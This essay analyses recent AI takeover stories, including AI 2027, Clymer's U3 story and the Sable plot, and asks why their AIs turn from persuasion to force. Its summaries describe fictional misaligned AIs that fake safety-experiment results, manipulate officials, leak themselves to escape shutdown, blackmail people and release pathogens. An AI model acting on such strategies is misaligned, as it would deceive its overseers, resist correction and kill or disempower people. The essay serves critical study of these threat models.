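# Why recent AI takeover stories treat persuasion alone as insufficient to remove humanity

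## What persuasion and force are each asked to do in a takeover story

An AI takeover story is speculative writing that follows an artificial intelligence from its training to the point where it holds effectively all power over the world. People who work on AI safety or forecasting write most of these stories. They use them to look for gaps in the abstract claim that a machine much cleverer than people would defeat humanity, because writing one means specifying the company that built the machine, the officials who trusted it and the day the humans lost.

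In several of these stories, all written since 2024, the AI gains much of its power by communicating. It advises, lobbies, flatters and lies, and people give it what it asks for. Later it releases a pathogen, and at first it seems odd that it would need one after gaining so much through persuasion.

Three of the stories are the usual examples. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), an AI that governments trust kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* imagines an AI called U3 that wrecks civilisation with engineered pathogens and then rules the survivors. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows an AI called Sable. Sable spreads a cancer-causing virus, makes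 itself indispensable in treating the victims, and a few years later no longer needs humans.

The writers do not ask readers to believe every detail of their stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario a best guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they compare writing the later chapters to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare and says he does not expect progress to be so fast. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from the plausible ones. They offer only the ending as a prediction, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A pathogen in a story is therefore weak evidence that a real AI would use one, and somewhat better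 evidence of what the writer thought talk could not do, or could not do reliably.

### A machine with the wrong aims

The AI in each story is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky prefers the word "aim" and explains it with the chess computer Deep Blue, which desires nothing but works out where each move could lead and picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. He then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to its user's bank account, whose user asks it to buy a great television at a great price. Its possible moves include emails and phone calls to other people, and it could choose to mislead a seller in one of these the same way Deep Blue chooses a chess move.

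Karnofsky also describes how training could favour deception without anyone intending it. Developers train a system by trial and error. It answers a question, a human judge rates the answer, and the software shifts towards whatever earned good ratings. Suppose the judge holds a mistaken belief and rewards a false answer over the true one. The system could learn to answer honestly and accurately, or it could learn to work out what the judge will think is correct and give that answer. Both rules earn the same ratings when the judge is right, but the second earns more when the judge is wrong, so over a long enough run the training favours it.

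Karnofsky's argument is about what training rewards if developers take no specific countermeasures. It does not show that any particular system has learned the bad rule, but it helps explain why the AIs in these stories are good with people from the beginning, since the training that makes them useful also gives them practice in winning approval.

Controlling the whole world would help an AI achieve almost any aim, and so would making sure that nobody can switch it off. An AI with an odd aim could therefore have a reason to seek power even if it had no ill will towards anyone.

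A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The AIs in the stories generally reach that level, but they do not all start there, and Yudkowsky and Soares think much less would be enough. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts their argument that an AI on a par with a moderate human genius would already outcompete people. It could copy itself almost immediately, whereas a human takes about twenty years to raise to adulthood, and the copies would think faster, work without breaks and share one goal. Copying matters a good deal for persuasion because many copies could each lobby a different senator at the same time, which a single human lobbyist cannot do.

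### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion here means changing what people believe or do through communication. The definition is deliberately broad and includes flattery, deception and good advice, since an adviser whose recommendations keep turning out well gains influence without saying anything false. Payment and blackmail are borderline cases. AI Frontiers lists both among the ways an AI without a body might first get people to act for it, and both count as persuasion because they still work through a decision the person makes. Force, such as a bullet, a locked door or a virus, has its effect whether or not the person agrees.

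Yudkowsky and Soares cite a real case, which AI Frontiers also describes. A language model with an X account named Truth_Terminal asked its audience for funds to hire a server, and donations left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that some people will give a machine money when it asks. But a fundraiser can ignore everyone who chooses not to donate, and an AI attempting a takeover may not be able to ignore the people it fails to persuade.

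Superpersuasion is the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything, beyond what the best human persuaders can do. It is a much stronger idea than ordinary persuasion, and a disputed one. Kokotajlo and colleagues say a superintelligence might be able to talk a stranger into betraying his country, but they are not sure, so their plot does not assume superpersuasion. Their AI does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, very well and very fast, for an audience that already has reasons to trust it. They add that the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

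That concession makes the early part of the story easier to believe, but it creates a problem later, because even a superb lobbyist leaves some people unconvinced. This report uses "holdout" for a person who does not comply, either because persuasion failed or because it never reached them.

### Gaining control, keeping control and ending human life

"Removing humanity" could mean taking control from humans, keeping that control, or ending human life, and the case for or against persuasion depends on which is meant. An AI gains control when its choices, rather than those of humans, determine what happens. It keeps control by resisting whatever could reverse this, such as a change of government, a person shutting it off, or another AI.

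Suppose a government has an AI adviser. Ministers consult it first about tax tables, then about the budget, and later about defence and senior appointments. Its advice is good, and ministers who ignore it make worse decisions than their colleagues and lose their posts to people who listen. After some years the cabinet adopts every recommendation. Ministers still sign the papers, but the adviser in effect governs the country. It has gained control by persuasion alone, and nobody has come to harm.

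Whether the AI can keep control is less clear. The ministers could stop reading its advice. A new party could win an election on a promise to shut the system down, and the army would presumably obey that party. The AI has to keep persuading people, including some new ones each year.

As for ending human life, nothing has happened at all. Everyone whom the AI persuaded is alive, and probably quite pleased with the government.

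A takeover is an event or process by which misaligned AI ends up holding effectively all power. Disempowerment means that humans are alive but can no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. Extinction means that every human is dead. A takeover disempowers humans by definition, but extinction requires something more. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), which reconstructs the best-known book-length argument on the subject, treats it as a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring all resources on earth, including humans, under its control. That premise is compatible with human survival, since owners often keep their resources.

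Ending human life by persuasion alone would be hard. An AI adviser might talk two governments into a nuclear war, but the missiles would do the killing, and persuasion would only be the means of getting them used. A purer case would be an AI that convinced everyone to stop having children, so that the species died out in about a century without violence. That plan would need everyone, though, and a few thousand holdouts who kept raising families could undo it. Running a country takes far fewer believers, because the rest will mostly go along with whoever is in charge.

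Force can kill people whom persuasion could never win over, but it is a poor way to keep power stations running. An AI that killed everyone early would lose the technicians who maintain its data centres, and would soon stop working. The stories therefore tend to involve a robot economy, meaning factories, mines and power plants that AI can run and expand without human labour. The AI needs many living, cooperative people until that economy exists. After that, it can survive the final step, the point in a story at which humans die or lose their last means of resistance.

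### Social manipulation in earlier writing

Writers on AI risk first took up persuasion to answer the objection that a program on a sealed computer cannot physically act on the world. Yudkowsky replied that a mind well beyond the human level could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and he tested a weaker version of the claim in a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who has to keep talking for an agreed minimum time. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. Yudkowsky played the AI and reported that the gatekeeper in the first test let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversation secret, so outsiders cannot judge how he did it. The game is also limited because the AI has to persuade only one person, who has promised to listen.

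Persuasion has an even smaller part in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing vials that arrive by post, and the contents become the first stage of a molecular technology that needs no further human help. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives social manipulation a more prominent place, as one of six "superpowers" alongside hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster. In Bostrom's outline of a takeover, the AI first prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if necessary, and then carries out its plan in the open.

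Older scenarios also combined persuasion with physical technology. The AI talked its way out of a sealed computer, then used the technology to take over. Stories since 2024 keep both parts and usually make the physical one a biological weapon, but they no longer seal the AI in a computer. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, notes this change in his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. People once objected that nobody would be foolish enough to connect such a system to the internet or let it near a factory, and he thinks the only sensible response today is to laugh. With no guard to persuade, the AI in recent stories has the much larger task of persuading governments, companies and the public.

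### Proposed reasons for the weapon

Writers and critics have offered several explanations of why an AI with so much influence would still turn to force.

- Some people may be impossible to persuade, or out of reach, and a few of them might be able to do serious damage.
- Influence over a whole population may be too unreliable. People change their minds, and they talk to one another.
- Living humans might build a rival AI, that is, another powerful AI with different goals. A rival could also exist already.
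- Humans take up land, energy and materials. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position to that of orangutans, whose forest people clear because they want the land, without bearing the animals any malice.

Alexander also suspects that the Sable story includes hacking and bioweapons for dramatic reasons, so that the AI seems to have earned control of an economy that people would have handed over to it anyway.

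The explanations concern different tasks. Holdouts and unreliable influence make control harder to gain and keep. A rival AI would threaten that control even in a country where every voter was content. Competition for land and energy could give an AI a reason to kill people even after its control was secure. Someone unconvinced by these explanations can still expect a takeover through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many voluntary decisions to replace people with AI. This would require neither a seizure of power nor a pathogen.

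## Where persuasion stops and force begins in the stories

The AIs in these stories turn to weapons at very different points. One uses them after it has won every argument that matters, and another because winning those arguments would take too long. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses a weapon to make people depend on its help. In a story from 2026, two AIs prepare weapons and then use them as leverage in bargaining. In each case, the writer had to decide what the AI could not get through communication, or could not get in time.

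### Killing after control is secure

The persuasion in the race ending of *AI 2027* begins inside a fictional American company, OpenBrain. A committee of executives and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite evidence that it is working against them. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 can tell from the company's internal messages what evidence would make the committee stop the project. It makes sure that such evidence never appears, and it supplies plenty of evidence that it deserves more trust. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't consider this difficult, because the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine and China is close behind.

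By December 2027, Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it keeps giving slanted advice and trading favours instead. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, though the killing comes two and a half years later.

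In between, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both militaries give their machines more authority. Factories fill special economic zones and produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 has no rival, and its values are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, but people believe its goal is for both countries to flourish.

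By this stage, persuasion seems to have given the AIs everything they have sought. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but most people wouldn't resist anyway, because the AIs have so thoroughly captured political institutions. Those who are still frightened can post angry messages or enjoy the new entertainment, and most choose the entertainment. When the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, Consensus-1 asks to expand into the areas where humans live and gets permission with little trouble.

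For about three months, the AI builds around people. Then it finds them "too much of an impediment", and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few the weapons missed, such as sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival.

The stated reason for the killing is therefore the need for space. In those last months nobody is organising a revolt and no government is refusing to give up land. But permission to build on a prairie does not remove the people who live there, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe no attempt to persuade them to leave. The AI had already arranged a luxurious income for everyone, so it could presumably have offered each family a bigger house somewhere else, and many would have taken it. Nobody in the story tries this, so the story is not evidence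 that it would fail.

Consensus-1's design may give it a further motive to remove people. Agent-4 built Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, which included gathering resources and eliminating potential threats, and Consensus-1 inherits the values of both its predecessors. People without power are a small threat, but an AI that waits years to be surer of success might still take small threats into account. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give this as the reason, but they do write that Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want, much as most humans have almost none for what insects want. An AI with values like those would need only a fairly minor inconvenience as a reason to remove people.

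### Force as a way to save time

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, never wins people over as fully as Consensus-1 does. It keeps the trust of its developer, the fictional company OpenEye, largely by cheating. Its malware controls OpenEye's data centres, so it can decide the result of every safety experiment. It makes promising methods for reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and flawed ones look like breakthroughs. When a rival AI called Claudius accuses U3 of misalignment, officials dismiss the warning because they think lagging companies have every incentive to call OpenEye reckless.

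This keeps U3 hidden but does not give it an army or an economy. To get those, U3 would have to wait for heads of state to put it into their militaries and for chief executives to run their companies on it. Clymer writes that U3 "can't wait for human decisions", which have to pass through one memo after another in a large bureaucracy. He does not suggest that these leaders would refuse.

Meanwhile, U3's rivals are growing more capable and more numerous. OpenEye's closest American competitors were only about four months behind at the end of 2025. U3 has nearly run out of ways to improve its own software, and once its rivals reach the same plateau, the AI that controls the most chips will be the strongest. U3 has replaced some rivals with imitations that share its goals, but others are too well defended to be worth attacking. It chooses the surest path, even though that path is more violent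 than it would have liked.

A deadline can favour force even when persuasion works well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lobbying has a 90% chance of giving U3 control of the major militaries but takes three years, and that each year there is a one-in-three chance that a rival overtakes U3. The chance that U3 is still ahead after three years is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%, so lobbying succeeds only about 27% of the time. An attack that could begin at once and had a 50% chance of success would be the better bet. Clymer gives no such figures, but his plot depends on something like this being true.

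U3 is also at a physical disadvantage, because humans outnumber robots by a million to one in the summer of 2026. Clymer describes the weapon as an equaliser because it would reduce humanity to U3's low level of physical control. U3 could then rebuild industry faster than its competitors.

U3 uses deception for much of its preparation. The staff of its laboratories think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Planted messages convince the CIA that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and convince Chinese leaders that America is planning a strike of its own. A faked call from a commander then gets an American ship to open fire. (Clymer's dates conflict here, since the call goes out in July 2026 but the epidemic, which comes two weeks into the war, begins in June.) U3 hopes for a full nuclear war that would weaken its enemies further, but doesn't get one because national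 security officials become suspicious about how the fighting started. This is the clearest failure of manipulation in Clymer's story, but U3 already has its pathogens by then.

After releasing the pathogens, U3 goes back to persuading people, now from a much stronger position. It has already chosen criminal groups and cult leaders who are easy to manipulate and protected them against the disease. They join its hidden industrial bases as its first workforce. U3 also offers heads of state in sealed shelters vaccines and disease-resistant crops in return for surrender. By then a fifth of the world's population is dead, and Russia accepts. Some governments refuse on principle or because they distrust an AI that is murdering their citizens. The United States and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities. Even after the plague, U3 persuades only some of the governments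 it approaches and has to defeat the rest in a war.

By January 2027 only 3% of the world's population is alive, which would be roughly 250 million people. U3's human soldiers collect survivors and tell them that other AIs, with colder goals, would have done the same thing. Clymer calls this a partial truth. People keep working for U3 until robots outnumber human labourers in 2031. U3 could then easily kill everyone left, but it still has "a grain of morality", which is enough for it to spend the few resources needed to keep them alive. They live under glass domes, with gardens and robot servants, and have no say in what happens outside.

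Clymer's story ends in disempowerment. Most of humanity dies because U3 is in a hurry to gain control, and U3 stops killing once its control is secure. Consensus-1 starts killing at the same point in its own story. By then neither AI has anything to fear from people, and the endings differ because the writers gave the AIs different values.

### A weapon that makes people ask for help

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the weapon appears in the middle of the plot. The AI, Sable, escapes from its developer, Galvanic (called DeepAI in Scott Alexander's review), and spends several months gathering money and helpers. According to SuperSummary, it befriends isolated people, takes remote jobs using a generated face on video, runs scams and influences lobbyists. It also undermines rival AI companies by spoiling their training runs, creating scandals and turning researchers against their employers.

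Sable cannot reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no connection to the outside world. In SuperSummary's account, it turns to a weapon to weaken human control before a competitor could emerge from one of these laboratories, but it still depends on human infrastructure.

Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable avoids a disease that would kill everyone, because it would also stop the data centres. The illness it chooses kills more slowly, and people can treat it with Sable's help. SuperSummary describes a virus that lets Sable choose whom to save.

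People trying to stay alive do most of what follows. They devote every GPU in the world (the chips that run AI systems) to Sable-mini, the version Galvanic released to the public, because it can design a cure for each patient. Within a week, researchers make it efficient enough to halve the time per patient. After six months a tenth of the world's population has died, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories then start building humanoid robots to replace the dead. Alexander notes that because the virus keeps mutating, society can only just stay ahead of it by deploying AI as fast as possible.

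Sable therefore uses force to make persuasion easier. In an ordinary year, a health minister could turn down an AI's offer to run the hospitals, and voters might approve. During the pandemic, he would be refusing the only available treatment. People can accept that treatment without liking Sable or trusting it very much.

Sable still needs people after the pandemic. Three years after it emerges, a shrinking human population runs the world's infrastructure alongside the robots. Until then Sable has been unable to improve itself safely, because the usual training methods might change its goals, just as Galvanic's training had failed to give it the intended goals. It then comes to understand its own workings well enough to rewrite itself without changing its preferences. Soon afterwards it becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs anyone.

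In Alexander's summary, the AI then either kills humans directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares think deliberate killing is likelier, according to SuperSummary, though no one survives in any version. Without deliberate killing, waste heat could boil the oceans, or solar collectors could destroy crops and block sunlight.

In *Part II*, an index to the online answers about the story in If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this ending as their best guess about what is physically possible. They are much less attached to the events before it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they write that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the contents of chapter 9, skipping chapter 8, which contains both the influence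 campaign and the pandemic. On their own account, the pandemic is a weapon an AI might use while it is still too weak to do without people, and a faster-growing AI might never go through that period.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the changes made for the 2026 video version of the story, which had 40 minutes to cover the plot and the book's main arguments. The video's Sable is more like current language models. It reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable is a single mind spread across 200,000 chips. The video also drops the several waves of the pandemic for simplicity. None of the eight main changes listed concerns the purpose of the pandemic or the way humanity ends. The plot apparently does not need the book's more exotic assumptions about how Sable works, though the video's makers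 did not try telling it without the disease.

### Weapons as something to bargain with

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives persuasion a larger role than the group's earlier *AI 2027* did. The two main changes to the starting point are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it and that Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down.

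Agent-4 expects trouble and escapes early by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China, the copy partners with the country's leading AI, Deep-2, which is also misaligned. The American government has an AI called Elara-3 examine Agent-4, concludes that it is probably misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to turn it off.

Agent-4 responds by leaking itself onto the internet and writing to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that Washington shut it down because it would not be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It says they can watch everything it does and shut it down if it ever acts against them. The United States offers other countries computing power and access to Elara-3 if they accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil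 and Russia, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

Like Sable, Agent-4 then creates problems that it can help solve. It assists criminal groups, and crime falls sharply where governments bring it into law enforcement. As international tension rises, many governments put it in charge of targeting for their drones and missiles. Where they don't, it hides back doors in the military software.

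Even after all this, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10% (this is the characters' estimate, not the author's forecast), and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. They are also running out of time, since the United States has far more computing power and Elara-3 will soon be well ahead of them.

Their best opportunity comes when Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. American leaders are tempted to ignore the accompanying threats and carry on. Elara-3, which really does have the goals it was meant to have, convinces them they should make a deal. The United States limits its retaliation to Iran's drone infrastructure, and no wider war follows.

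Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly. They have conventional and biological weapons and are willing to use them, but they would probably lose. Elara-3 wants to avoid both the deaths a war would cause and the small risk of losing everything. The two misaligned AIs offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies, and humanity survives.

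U3 also had a shrinking lead, but it attacked. The main difference is that U3 expected to win. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could also have used force, but given their odds of winning, they had more to gain from threatening a war than from fighting one.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the one outside AI that understands what Agent-5 is doing makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. In the 2026 story, the AIs also face an adviser to the President that can see through the manipulation and is honest enough to say so. Agent-4 can still win over foreign governments, but it cannot count on winning over the President's, which matters most.

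Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that including more AIs would have changed their own story much. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a group of AIs could carry out a plan against humanity just as one AI could. They make an exception for a group in which one member already cares about humans. Elara-3 already cares about humans, so the peaceful ending does not contradict their argument.

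The 2026 story ends peacefully, but its author also considers it plausible that the deal breaks down, with a world war and an attempted takeover, and finds it hard to predict which outcome is more likely. Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's events are a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises.

### The four turning points compared

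The table sets out where each AI stands when it uses its weapon or, in the last case, decides to bargain with it.

| AI | What persuasion has won | What it has not won | Reason for the weapon | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-1 | Government, media, the military and permission to build almost anywhere | Land without people on it | Humans are in the way of its expansion | Nobody |
| U3 | Its developer's trust, laboratory staff and a war between two great powers | Armies and an economy, which would take too long to obtain | Rivals are catching up, and humans control nearly all physical resources | About 3% of humanity, under U3's rule |
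| Sable | Money, helpers and influence over people and institutions | Isolated military AI laboratories and enough computing power | A crisis weakens human control and makes people depend on it | Most people at first, and nobody after Sable becomes a superintelligence |
| Agent-4 and Deep-2 | China's leadership, more than a dozen other governments and some of their weapons | The United States, or a war that would cripple it | A threat strengthens their side of a bargain | Humanity, with a quarter of the universe beyond Earth |

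Rivals influence these decisions much more than outright refusal does. Three of the four plots include a rival that could overtake the AI, and in those three the AI turns to weapons before it has control. Consensus-1 has no rival and can wait until its control is complete. The isolated laboratories in Sable's story come closest to being holdouts, but Sable has never had the chance to persuade the people inside them.

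### What a writer can put on the page

The stories use weapons partly because it is hard to write about an AI much cleverer than the writer. Kokotajlo and colleagues left superpersuasion out of *AI 2027* both because they doubted it is possible and because they expected such claims to make readers sceptical.

AI 2027 gives Agent-5's listeners plenty of other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China. Its writers think the result, if anything, underestimates what superhuman persuasion could do, so the modest persuasion in the story is a poor guide to the limits they think persuasion has.

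Clymer interrupts his story to complain that he is 22, has not studied biology seriously since high school, and is trying to plan a war for something far more intelligent than himself. The outcome already seems obvious to him, as it would in a chess game where the much stronger player is also a queen ahead. But just announcing that U3 wins would be an appeal to a "superintelligence of the gaps", and part of him refuses to believe the ending until he can picture it. He finishes the story but warns that his guesses are probably wildly off.

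Weapons are easier for a writer to depict than superhuman persuasion. Readers already know that a plague can kill people, so a story can describe the empty shops and the hospitals without explaining how the disease works. But if a writer reports only that the AI said something irresistible, readers have to take it on trust, and any speech the writer supplies will be no better than a human could write. This probably leads writers to choose weapons more often, even if a real AI would find talking easier.

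Yudkowsky and Soares also worried that an accurate story about the future would be confusing and full of details that nobody would believe. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare it to explaining social media, globalisation and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or driven a car. They call the story they chose more plausible, "and thus less realistic". A pandemic is plausible to readers because they have all lived through one.

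The 2026 scenario's author acknowledges similar limits. He explored the branch where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war. He first tried endings in which the AIs did not use a new system to enforce their bargain, or used it to protect the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He ended up close to the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* and says he does not know whether this reflects something real or a lack of imagination.

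Alexander suspects that Sable's hacking and bioweapon are there for drama, and he thinks the drama makes the story harder to believe. In his Astral Codex Ten review, he complains that each new twist gives readers another chance to find the whole thing crazy. He prefers the duller process in *AI 2027*, where people gradually hand over the economy because it makes economic sense. He is not a neutral judge, because he rewrote that scenario in a more engaging style, and its ending also has a bioweapon. But the two plots support his criticism, since people in *AI 2027* give up control without any pandemic, so a takeover story does not need one.

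### The objection to vivid stories

A detailed story can make an unlikely chain of events feel likely. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of going as described once the earlier ones have, the whole plot has about an 11% chance (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). A reader who finds every step believable may still find the whole plot believable. Adding another step would lower the probability further, even though it would make the story more vivid.

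Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *If Anyone Builds It* that every detail is an opportunity for the story to be wrong, and they know that some people feel the danger more strongly when they can imagine a particular disaster. They reply that Sable's route is one of many to the same outcome, and that ten or a hundred stories would have made this clearer, but the book had no room for them. They rest their case on the general arguments in the book's first part, and they invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

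The arithmetic partly supports them. If ten independent routes to disaster each had an 11% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 69%. But routes that share an assumption are not independent. If all ten require an AI that becomes far more capable than people before anyone can correct its goals, disaster by these routes cannot be more likely than that assumption. Alexander's main complaint about the Sable story concerns such an assumption. An invented technique makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips. He thinks this lets the plot begin with one AI turning dangerous all at once, whereas he expects many competing AIs to improve over years. The video version drops the technique, but its makers still had to suppose that a more capable AI would have the wrong goals.

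If any detail can be wrong without counting against the forecast, it is also hard to say what would count against it before the end. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* recommends critiques of the book to viewers of the video, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. *AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates and quantities, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they want people to be able to check years later who was right. They also say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote each period in turn until they got to one, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

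The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares defends the claim that humanity loses, but it gives no special support to the pandemic, which is only one of many routes they have in mind. They also sketch an alternative in which AI spreads slowly through the economy, often doing things nobody quite intended, while people keep finding workarounds. Life is mostly fine until, one ordinary day, the AIs have become able to cut humans out if they act together. In this version, nobody releases a pathogen, and people install the machines themselves.

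## People who cannot be persuaded, and whether a weapon reaches them

The simplest reason for a persuasive AI to want a weapon is that some people will refuse to do what it asks. Even if persuasion fails on only a small fraction of the world's roughly 8 billion people, many holdouts remain, and some of them could undo a takeover by shutting the AI down or fighting it. A pathogen works without its victims' agreement, so an AI that wants to be sure of winning will use one.

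Some people would almost certainly resist persuasion. It is much less clear that they could do anything about the AI, or that a weapon would reach anyone the AI had failed to persuade.

Persuasion can fail for different reasons. A retired teacher might hear the AI's whole case and reject it, while a fisherman on a remote island might never hear from it. An officer might refuse to turn a key needed to launch a missile, and an engineer might be standing beside the switch that cuts power to a data centre. Because the officer and the engineer each hold a veto, a refusal from either could matter more than refusals from a million teachers.

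A disease would also affect these people differently. It would reach the teacher as easily as her neighbours who like the AI. The fisherman is hard to infect for the same reason he is hard to lobby. The officer may work in a sealed bunker that his government built to keep people alive through a war.

### The number of holdouts

If each of 8 billion people complies with probability p, the expected number of holdouts is 8 billion × (1 − p).

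| Chance that each person complies | Expected holdouts |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

These rates are invented and far higher than any that experiments on AI persuasion have measured. Even if the AI's failure rate were one in 8 billion, the expected number of holdouts would be one. If people decided independently, the chance of no holdouts would then be only about 37%.

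The formula gives the expected number of holdouts whether or not people influence one another, but influence affects where those holdouts are. Eight million of them could be one person in a thousand in every town, each surrounded by neighbours who have no interest in resisting, or they could be most of a country the size of Switzerland, with an army and a tax office. Only in the second case could they do much to resist.

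### How many people an AI needs

A plan to end the species by persuading everyone not to have children would fail if eight million people held out. The same number would usually make little difference in a national election, because a candidate needs only more votes than the other side. In *AI 2027*, four of the ten members of OpenBrain's committee vote against Agent-4, but Agent-4 keeps operating.

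Vetoes are a greater obstacle to persuasion than majority votes. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of persuading each of ten officials, who decide independently. If it needs six votes, it will get them more than 99.9% of the time. If any official can block the plan, it needs all ten, and its chance of success falls to about 60% (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times).

An AI might not have to persuade the person with the veto, though. It could persuade a superior to transfer him or to redesign the system so that nobody has to turn a key. American commanders in *AI 2027* do something similar when they set aside their discomfort and take humans out of military decisions, which leaves fewer officers who could refuse an order.

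RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes a mathematical model of this kind of change. Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to count the humans and AIs in "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement decides the matter for everyone. Humans can lose influence when someone automates them out of a decision, or when AIs in effect join the group that makes it. Boudreaux thinks a third mechanism is subtler: agenda control, in which an AI shapes the options people see without casting a vote.

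Agenda control could work without changing anyone's mind. Suppose three ministers have to choose a gas, nuclear or solar plant for a city. The first ranks them gas, nuclear, solar; the second nuclear, solar, gas; and the third solar, gas, nuclear. In head-to-head votes, gas beats nuclear, nuclear beats solar, and solar beats gas, each by two to one. An AI adviser that draws up the list of options can therefore get the nuclear plant by leaving off gas, the solar plant by leaving off nuclear, or the gas plant by leaving off solar, even if every minister votes sincerely.

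This depends on preferences that happen to form a loop, and on ministers who let the adviser write the list of options. If the adviser leaves out gas plants, a minister who thinks of them can still propose one. But where people rely on an AI for their options, it can get the outcome it wants even when many of them disagree with it.

Force can bring control without reaching everyone. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which a country of 9 million surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, though the Netherlands had already been fighting an invasion for several days. The Dutch military commander surrendered on the country's behalf, so the bombing had to persuade only a few people.

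### Which holdouts could do damage

Most people who distrust an AI have no weapons, no large supply of computer chips and no organisation behind them. The AI safety researchers in *AI 2027* are in this position. By 2028, they have become a joke because they have repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen. Many mellow after long conversations with Agent-5. Some remain suspicious, but they can only repeat their arguments, so the AI has no need to silence them.

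A few people could be dangerous to an AI that has not yet secured control. Some can launch nuclear weapons or order an army into a data centre, and others run large computing clusters or can bring millions of people onto the streets. A small team with enough chips might also try to build another AI.

A pandemic would be a strange way to deal with a few hundred dangerous holdouts. An AI that advises the government probably knows their names, and it could bribe, blackmail or discredit them, get them dismissed, or have them killed individually. These methods would not always work, but they target the right people. The holdouts therefore give an AI a reason to use some force, but they don't explain why it would kill 8 billion other people.

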